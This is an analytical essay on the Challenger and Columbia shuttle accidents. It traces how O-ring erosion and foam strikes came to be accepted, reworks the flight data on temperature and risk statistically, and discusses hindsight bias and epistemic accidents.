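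| Danger signal | Acknowledgement | Review | Acceptance | Next launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth flight, February 1984: erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol and Marshall open problem reports | Analysts put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches; in a test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still seals | "not a constraint to future launches" | April 1984 |
| Fifteenth flight, January 1985, at 53°F: blow-by in two field joints, heat damage to a secondary ring | Marshall's booster manager orders a summary of all erosion so far | Thiokol concludes that cold made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could show the same | "not desirable but is acceptable" | April 1985 |
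| Seventeenth flight, April 1985: a primary ring in a nozzle joint never seals and loses 0.171 inches; the secondary ring loses 0.032 | Marshall imposes a launch constraint | Engineers blame a leak test at too low a pressure | The booster manager waives the constraint | July 1985 |

At each review, people compared the new damage with damage they had already accepted. The original design allowed no erosion. After the tenth flight, erosion was acceptable up to 0.090 inches. After the fifteenth, blow-by was acceptable too, and a chart shown to NASA headquarters cited "redundancy" as part of the justification, although the Critical Items List had ruled it out two years earlier. On the seventeenth flight, one ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. The engineers explained that the leak test had let a faulty ring pass, and they raised the test pressure. One of the commissioners later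 suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that the limits had gone up as the damage did. Mulloy agreed, at least for the flight on which the primary ring had failed.

NASA's reporting rules made this worse. The tracking system concentrated on anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, and every anomaly that officials accepted enlarged the data base. If damage varies at random from flight to flight, with no trend, the chance that the *n*th flight has the worst damage so far is 1/*n*. A rule of reporting only record damage would then have a 50 percent chance of flagging the second flight but only a 4 percent chance of flagging the twenty-fifth, although the danger had not changed. Senior officials would hear less and less about the problem and could easily conclude that it had been solved.

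In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of Columbia, Vaughan explains why the engineers did not see a clear pattern at the time. She distinguishes three kinds of signal. Signals were *mixed* when a flight with less damage or none followed a bad one. The thirteenth and fourteenth flights, for example, came back with undamaged rings. *Weak* signals came from circumstances so unusual that people did not expect them to recur, such as the fifteenth flight's cold, which Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Signals became *routine* after that flight, when eight of the next nine flights had some O-ring damage in a field or nozzle joint and people began to take this as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

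The difficulty with Vaughan's concept is that engineers are supposed to revise their expectations. The first design of a new machine rests on guesses, some of which turn out to be too strict, and a test in which a badly cut ring still sealed is evidence. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, gives a reason to think that this revision was different. Officials had argued for a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The crack shows that the design has failed, so the uncracked part of the beam is not a margin of safety.

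His argument depends on whether anyone understood the cause. If engineers know what makes a crack grow and how fast, they can sensibly decide to tolerate it. Thiokol, however, calculated the maximum erosion from a curve fitted to test data. The data points lay as much as a factor of two above and below the curve, so erosion could be twice as deep as predicted. In the reviews, the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches. Twice that depth would exceed both the tested limit at the time, 0.095 inches, and the limit of 0.125 inches set by later tests.

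Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which a different company had built. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The original rule would have allowed only half that. Officials later argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, so the cracks stayed on record as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. Feynman accepted that the officials might be right, but he doubted that anyone knew cracks always grew slowly enough to be safe.

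### Six waivers and a closed entry

The launch constraint of July 1985 should have interrupted the cycle. Marshall's rules prohibited a launch while a critical part had an open problem, unless somebody had good reason to believe that the problem would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy took the rule to mean that he had to discuss the problem at each review and check that the damage was within previous experience, and he waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

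The constraint applied only to the nozzle joints, while Challenger's leak occurred in a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion calculation had been wrong about the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints as well. Mulloy replied that the nozzle ring had never been able to seal, and that the field joints were already leak-tested at the higher pressure, which would have exposed such a ring. Thiokol's engineers, however, considered the field joint more dangerous because its secondary ring was less likely to work.

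In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring entries, after Marshall had asked it to clear problems open for more than six months. Nobody had fixed the joint, and a task force was still testing possible designs. When the Rogers Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed closing the problem, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Because of the closure, the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's flight readiness review.

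NASA held these reviews at successive levels, from the contractor through Marshall and the shuttle programme office in Houston to headquarters. The reviews clearly show structural secrecy. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's analysis was 18 pages long and named low temperature as a factor. Two weeks later, the version for headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

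But Marshall and Thiokol did give headquarters a detailed account that August, covering every case of O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that the erosion history alone was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. A lack of information therefore does not fully explain why headquarters did not act, since officials had the facts, along with a recommendation to accept them from the people who knew the joint best.

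### Boisjoly's memo and the teleconference

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had seen the blackened grease from the January 1985 flight, and the failure of the nozzle ring in April alarmed him further. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would result in "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to work on the problem. The copy of the memo published by the Online Ethics Center shows that his manager, J. R. Kapp, concurred.

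Thiokol responded three weeks later, when Lund announced a task force, but the group had trouble getting help from other departments. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report on the task force's work with the word "HELP!" and wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the effort. The shuttle kept flying during this time. Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told only his colleagues on the task force.

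On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been the fifteenth flight, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C). That evening engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center held a teleconference, which the Rogers Commission later reconstructed from testimony. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would respond more slowly, and compared it to trying to push a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

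Managers at Marshall attacked the reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Someone also pointed out that the twenty-second flight had blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot and blacker grease. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

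Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with sketches and photographs, until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. When the teleconference resumed, a Marshall manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the teleconference.

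Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that he had spent that evening trying to prove it would not work. No one could have proved that, since the joints had held on every earlier flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing against the launch afterwards, but Marshall's managers did not mention the dispute to the officials who made the final decision. The joint was at about 31°F (just below 0°C) at launch.

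### What the flight record showed about temperature

The engineers had strong laboratory evidence that cold slows an O-ring's recovery. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, researchers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the researchers stopped the test. These results did not support a limit of 53°F in particular, because the ring was already too slow at 75°F. Mulloy could also cite two tests at 30°F in which rings sealed in time, although neither test used a real joint.

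The flight record would have made a stronger case, but nobody had analysed it properly. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers considered only the flights with damage. The seven flights with damage to field-joint O-rings had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which looks like no pattern at all. The undamaged flights make the difference:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
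|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

A chart of only the damaged flights shows how warm it was when damage occurred. A launch decision depends on how often damage occurred when it was cold, and calculating that requires the total number of cold flights. The flights with no damage were all warm, and this was most of the evidence. *Case study*, a lesson from an online statistics course, explains that these flights had seemed to contribute no information about temperature.

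If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 24. The chance that all four cold flights would be among them is the number of ways to choose four flights from seven, divided by the number of ways to choose four from 24:

35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3 percent

This figure somewhat overstates the case. The 66°F cut-off came from looking at the results, which makes any pattern look more striking. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so only 23 flights have data, and the chance rises to 0.4 percent. Which joints are counted matters much more. If nozzle joints are included, 14 flights had damage, and the chance that they would include all four cold flights is 1,001 in 10,626, or about 9 percent. Somebody who looked at all the O-ring damage could reasonably have been unsure about temperature.

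Cold was associated with field-joint damage even among flights that had the same leak test. From the tenth flight on, technicians tested the field joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas through to the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so the test might have caused the extra damage. But of the 15 flights after the change, six had field-joint damage, including all four cold ones. By the same calculation as before, the chance of that is 15 in 1,365, or about 1 percent, if temperature made no difference. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written for the National Research Council after the accident, also found, using a statistical model, that temperature had a significant effect on erosion in the field joints and test pressure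 did not.

For flights with the higher test pressure, the committee's formula for the probability *p* that hot gas would erode a given primary ring at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit is

ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

The formula gives each joint about a 3 percent chance of erosion at 70°F. At 53°F the chance is about 33 percent, or an average of two of the six field joints, which matches the erosion found on the flight at that temperature. At 31°F it is 95 percent, but the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F, so this estimate extends the curve 22 degrees beyond the data. The committee's 90 percent confidence interval for it ran from 50 to 100 percent.

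Erosion of the primary ring would destroy the shuttle only if gas also got past that ring, damaged the secondary ring and got past that one too. On earlier flights, gas had got past about 29 percent of the eroded primary rings, and had damaged the secondary ring in two of the seven joints where this happened. No secondary ring had ever failed, so nobody could estimate the chance of the last step from the flight record. If we assume it was one in four, the committee's method gives a 1 to 12 percent chance that a field joint would fail on the mission.

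In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the 23 flights. They too found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. An analyst with these numbers could have argued convincingly for a delay, but would also have had to admit that Challenger would probably survive the launch. It is therefore not surprising that the engineers could not meet a demand to prove that the joint would fail.

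Some critics have blamed the engineers for the missing analysis. The best known is Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, who argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but had failed to show the evidence for it. He argued that a single plot of damage against temperature for all flights would have shown it. *Challenger*, an online discussion of the data, quotes Michael Friendly, who in 2001 called the episode perhaps "the most poignant missed opportunity in the history of statistical graphics". Boisjoly and three co-authors replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that his plot used temperatures the engineers did not have that night, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and showed overall damage when the engineers' argument was about blow-by.

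Boisjoly's testimony supports at least part of this reply. He told the Rogers Commission that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings responded. On the day itself, the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts. The criticism is much fairer when applied to NASA and Thiokol than to Boisjoly. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol identified temperature as a factor and worked out how cold the O-rings had been, and it could have worked out their temperatures on the other flights too. Both organizations had a year to compare temperatures with inspection results, and neither did.

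The temperature effect was therefore an unknown known of the same kind as the unread log data from the Deepwater Horizon's well. Reviewing the hazard log would not have revealed the gap, because the log listed the leak, its cause and its worst outcome. To find it, someone would have had to ask under what conditions the damage got worse.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people in the shuttle programme how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers generally put the chance at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

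The record of earlier rocket flights supported the engineers. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also had two boosters, which roughly doubled the chance of a booster failure. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people and that its probability of success was therefore "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

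Engineers disagreed with each other about the risk, as well as with managers. For the main engines, NASA's management gave a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, engineers at Marshall gave 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, gave 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The Marshall engineers' estimate was more than thirty times as high as that of Rocketdyne's engineers, which suggests that working for the manufacturer may also have influenced the estimates.

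The shuttle's first 24 successful flights were very weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is almost 100 percent for *p* = 1/100,000, but it is still 79 percent for *p* = 1/100 and about 38 percent for *p* = 1/25. The damage to the O-rings was much more informative, because a machine with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should hardly ever come close to failing. By treating the damage as normal, NASA discarded the best evidence it had about the true rate. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

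### A mistake or a gamble

Many people concluded after the accident that managers had known the danger and launched anyway to stay on schedule. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer, but it did not accuse managers of expecting a disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission believed that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

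Vaughan started from a similar suspicion and used rule violations as her test for misconduct, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalls that her own mistakes then led her to mistakes in the documentary record, which turned her study into a revisionist account. She concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Even waivers, which can sound like evasions, were an official NASA procedure with its own forms and signatures.

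A good deal of evidence supports Vaughan. Marshall and Thiokol presented the complete history of the danger to headquarters in August 1985, which people who are hiding a danger do not usually do. NASA also stopped flights for problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so it was not simply putting the schedule first. Hardy refused to launch against Thiokol's objection even while he was attacking its reasoning. A manager who believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 does not think he is gambling, although Feynman suspected that some of these estimates were meant for people outside NASA.

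Still, the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had broken a NASA rule by failing to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston. Late on the night before the launch, Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention that Thiokol's engineers had just spent the evening arguing against the launch. Mulloy said that the matter belonged to his own level and had been resolved there. He may well have believed this, but he withheld from Aldrich the fact most likely to have stopped the launch.

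Vaughan's account better explains the years before 1986, when dozens of people openly accepted the damage for reasons that seemed good to them. It is less convincing for the last night, when managers overruled the objections of their own people who knew the joint best. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. After the accident, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible and others retired early, which makes sense if they had gambled. But if they had sincerely judged the damage by a baseline that had shifted over the years, their successors could make the same mistake with another part of the shuttle.

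## When a warning counts as evidence: Columbia and the problem of hindsight

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the booster would fail. Seventeen years later, NASA's engineers faced a similar demand for proof. After a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003, they wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers expected them to show first that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without the pictures, and nobody took any. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole that the foam had made, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

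### The burden of proof

Organizations accept some kinds of knowledge more readily than others. A reviewer can compare a measurement or test result with a limit, but it is harder to know what to do with an impression, such as a mechanic's feeling that a generator sounds wrong or some testers' unease about a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. An engineer who reports that nobody knows how bad the damage is has even less data to present.

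Whether an organization acts on such warnings depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose engineers at the peroxide warehouse estimate the chance of a fire this year at somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. If someone has to show that the warehouse is safe, this range is far too wide, and the company must find out more before opening the warehouse. If someone has to show that the warehouse is dangerous, the same range is too vague to justify closing it.

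Demanding proof of danger especially hinders early warnings, because the person raising the concern usually needs a test to support it, and a manager has to approve the test. If the manager wants evidence before approving it, the concern goes no further.

NASA's written rules required those who wanted to fly to show that it was safe. When officials classed a problem as an *in-flight anomaly*, someone had to fix it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA also said that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not true in practice. According to its *Report Volume I* (2003), managers during Columbia's last flight required engineers to prove that the foam strike had made the shuttle unsafe.

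### How foam became a maintenance problem

The orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, rode into space attached to a large external tank. Foam on the tank kept its very cold fuel from boiling and stopped ice from forming. During the return through the atmosphere, thousands of fragile tiles protected the orbiter from heat, and panels of a tougher material, reinforced carbon-carbon, protected the front edges of its wings.

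The original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, so the heat shield only had to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. But the tank shed foam from the beginning. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

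The Board and Vaughan, who worked on its staff, differ somewhat on how people first saw this damage. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan writes that NASA had expected from the design stage to replace damaged tiles and had budgeted for it as maintenance. She found no trail of worried memos like the one that preceded Challenger. The Board describes more concern at the start, and quotes engineers who said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia for its first flight if they had known how much debris would hit it. Either way, each safe landing made the foam look more like a maintenance problem. By 1990 NASA was calling it a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long an orbiter needed between flights, so the hazard was on record but in the wrong category.

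Officials also used two labels almost interchangeably. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA knew about, could not eliminate and was willing to tolerate. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. In June 1992 a foam strike caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed its record of the strike as an accepted risk, and another office closed its record as not a safety issue. By NASA's definitions, both labels required people to understand the threat, but nobody had established why the foam came off. Vaughan reports that NASA set up systems after Challenger to track trends in anomalies, but the Board found that it had not adequately analysed the trend in foam losses.

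NASA had reacted very differently to an earlier debris strike. In December 1988, material from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. The next day, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, later said that Atlantis looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". One tile was missing, and by luck there was a thick aluminium plate behind it. NASA then changed the material on the booster's nose.

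Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left *bipod ramp*, a wedge of foam that workers shaped by hand where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. On 7 October 2002, during a launch of Atlantis, a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off this ramp and gouged a hole about three inches deep in the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss from the ramp that it had noticed. Managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline that fell after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

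At the flight readiness review on 31 October, the tank project argued that it was safe to fly because foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights. It also said, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The office had counted losses over 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps alike, although only the left one had ever shed foam. One loss from 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which would explain the estimate. But NASA already knew of four losses from the left ramp. Usable pictures exist for 71 flights before Columbia's last, so those four losses alone give a rate of about 1 in 18. The Board found two more losses in old pictures and, counting Columbia's own, put the rate at about 1 in 10.

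The Board believed the schedule influenced these decisions. NASA's leaders had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Classifying the foam problem as an in-flight anomaly would have required someone to resolve it before the next launch. Linda Ham, who later chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, attended the October review and did not object. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she looked at the charts again and wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She seems to have been thinking mainly of the next launch, which would also need a justification.

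### The tile study of 1990

NASA had received a detailed analysis of debris damage to the heat shield twelve years before Columbia was lost. After Challenger, it approached Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, to study some part of the shuttle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that Paté-Cornell expected NASA to work exhaustively on the O-rings, so she chose the heat shield tiles to "try to get the next one". She and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

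Their method, which they also described in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), was to divide the orbiter's surface into zones and estimate four probabilities for each:

1. that a tile comes loose, because debris hits it or because its glue is poor;
2. that neighbouring tiles follow;
3. that heat burns through a gap of the resulting size;
4. that the burn-through disables something the orbiter cannot fly without.

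A loss requires all four, so multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of a loss from each zone, and combining the zones gives the total. That total was about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Debris accounted for some 40 percent of it, or 1 in 2,500. If the debris figure was right and stayed the same, the chance of losing at least one orbiter to debris-damaged tiles in 113 flights was about 4 percent. About 85 percent of the total risk came from 15 percent of the tile area.

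According to INFORMS's *Space Shuttle Risk Assessment Again Available from Operations Research Association* (2003), the study reached the final of a leading award competition in 1993, and NASA wrote to the two researchers about the importance of their work. Paté-Cornell described the practical results in Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003). The Kennedy Space Center did special tests on the most critical tiles, and she heard that the Marshall center had improved the attachment of the foam. The Johnson Space Center in Houston, where managers would later decide what to do about Columbia, told her it saw no reason to change tile maintenance.

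The study covered only tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit the carbon panels, so the study did not predict the accident. A risk of 1 in 2,500 would hardly have stopped a launch either, since working engineers had put the shuttle's total risk at around 1 in 100. But anyone who used the study in January 2003 would have seen that the danger of a strike depends very much on where it lands. NASA could have learned from it that falling foam could destroy an orbiter by damaging its heat shield, though not that the carbon panels were weak. NASA also had no procedure for updating a hazard analysis after something went wrong in flight, so a new foam strike did not prompt anyone to revisit the earlier work.

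### Three requests for pictures

NASA's photo analysts saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. The foam was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, according to NASA (2011), and hit the wing at more than 400 miles an hour, tumbling at least 18 times a second. No camera showed exactly where it hit. One had stopped tracking the shuttle, one was out of focus, and another showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen so large a piece hit an orbiter so late in its ascent.

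The US military could photograph an orbiter in space. NASA staff made three separate attempts to get its help:

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Five days later, Hale asked the military to start planning |
| 21 January | Bob White, a contractor's manager whose staff were studying the strike | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked a military office what a request would involve |
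| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, on behalf of the engineers studying the strike | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | The next day, Shack passed on that the shuttle programme was not asking for pictures |

Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, co-led the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers. He wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He explained that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down.

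On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Ham about the contacts with the military. Ham asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of the managers did. NASA then cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers also doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could see.

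The engineers took this as the answer to their own request. A manager had told Pam Madera, the team's other leader, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The team met the same afternoon and concluded that it could not show such a need. When investigators later asked what the phrase meant, most of the team shrugged.

After the meeting Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He mentioned the NASA posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in Mission Control, offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would have to agree and only definite data would persuade them.

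### A formula used outside its range

The only analysis that the engineers could offer came from a formula called Crater, which estimates how deep a hole a piece of debris will make in a tile. For a given tile, speed and type of debris, the predicted depth is proportional to

*d* × (*L*/*d*)⁰·⁴⁵

where *L* is the length of the debris and *d* its diameter. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with small projectiles, of at most 3 cubic inches. The Boeing analysts applied it to a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across, and the Board put the volume of the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the tested maximum. Compared with a test cylinder 3 inches long and ⅜ inch across, the formula gives a hole about eleven times as deep at the same speed. It may or may not be right about that, because nobody had tested anything close to this size. Using the density and speed in the Boeing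 analysis, the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds and had some two million times the energy in the heat shield's specification, although it struck at a shallow angle.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and didn't account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but a formula that overestimates damage from small pieces doesn't necessarily overestimate it from a piece hundreds of times larger.

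For the carbon panels they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through if it struck at an angle of more than 15 degrees. In one of the trajectories they considered, the debris hit a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and they did no further analysis of the panels.

The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced engineers in California. When the team presented its results on 24 January, it said that the foam was far larger than anything in the tests and stressed that nobody knew where the foam had hit. The historian Brown, whose argument the introduction to *NASA Cultures* summarizes, therefore goes too far in saying that Boeing's engineers were unaware of the formula's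 limits because a computer did the calculation for them. They did, however, overestimate how much the formula could tell them.

So many people came to that presentation that some had to stand in the hallway. The team concluded that its analysis, with all its uncertainties, did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, summarized this for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham asked about the conclusion, and the two agreed that the foam was a turnaround issue. They thus treated the analysis's failure to find a danger as a finding that there was none. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

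But the engineers were not sure that Columbia was in trouble. On 26 January, after Boeing completed the last part of the analysis, Rocha himself wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked a group of engineers, including Rocha, whether they all agreed, and they did. Most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted the pictures, and they had good reason to look at the wing, but they did not know it had a hole in it.

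### The case against hindsight

An account like this one makes the accident look easy to foresee, partly because it leaves out most of what NASA was dealing with. When Ham's team met on 21 January, it discussed excess weight, a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a communications problem before it reached the foam. Orbiters had always come back with debris damage, and the only one NASA had lost, Challenger, was lost for a different reason.

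The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic argument about this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had many indications of a Japanese attack in 1941, including decoded diplomatic messages, but other evidence pointed to an attack on the Soviet Union or Southeast Asia, or to sabotage in Hawaii. Wohlstetter called the useful indications *signals* and the irrelevant or misleading ones *noise*. She concluded that the officials had the relevant information, but also too much that was irrelevant. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, because by then everyone knows which disaster it was a signal of.

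The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among people who did not know. Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

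In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later asked people to recall their predictions, most overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. This is a reason to be careful with testimony given after an accident. Several NASA managers said that accepting the case for flying in October 2002 had been a serious error, but they said so after Columbia was lost. Ham's "lousy" e-mail is better evidence because she wrote it while Columbia was still in orbit.

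Vaughan warns in *NASA Cultures* against "the luxuries of retrospection", but the Board sometimes relied on hindsight. It called the October strike a "strong signal" that engineers had ignored, and listed eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, including a brief mention of Columbia's foam strike at an unrelated meeting.

Some of the knowledge that now makes the danger seem obvious did not exist in January 2003, because nobody had yet fired a large piece of foam at a carbon panel. Investigators did so that July, and Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports that the foam punched a hole. The Board's findings, as published by Spaceflight Now, also state that the panels could withstand much harder impacts than their specification required, so the engineers who called them resilient were partly right.

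### Epistemic accidents

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) argues that some accidents are impossible to foresee, even for people who do everything right. He calls them *epistemic accidents*. They happen because engineers hold a belief that is false but logical and well founded. Engineers can never test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they have to judge whether their tests are similar enough to real use. Before the machine fails, a mistaken judgment can look exactly like a correct one.

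Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch squares with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear would open one square like a flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets, but decades of experience and many experiments had led them to believe that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one.

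Downer contrasts such accidents with the "normal accidents" that Charles Perrow described, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Perrow's example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved a blocked filter, stuck valves and a tag that hid a warning light. These faults are unlikely to combine in the same way again. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind them, and they are more common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience to learn from.

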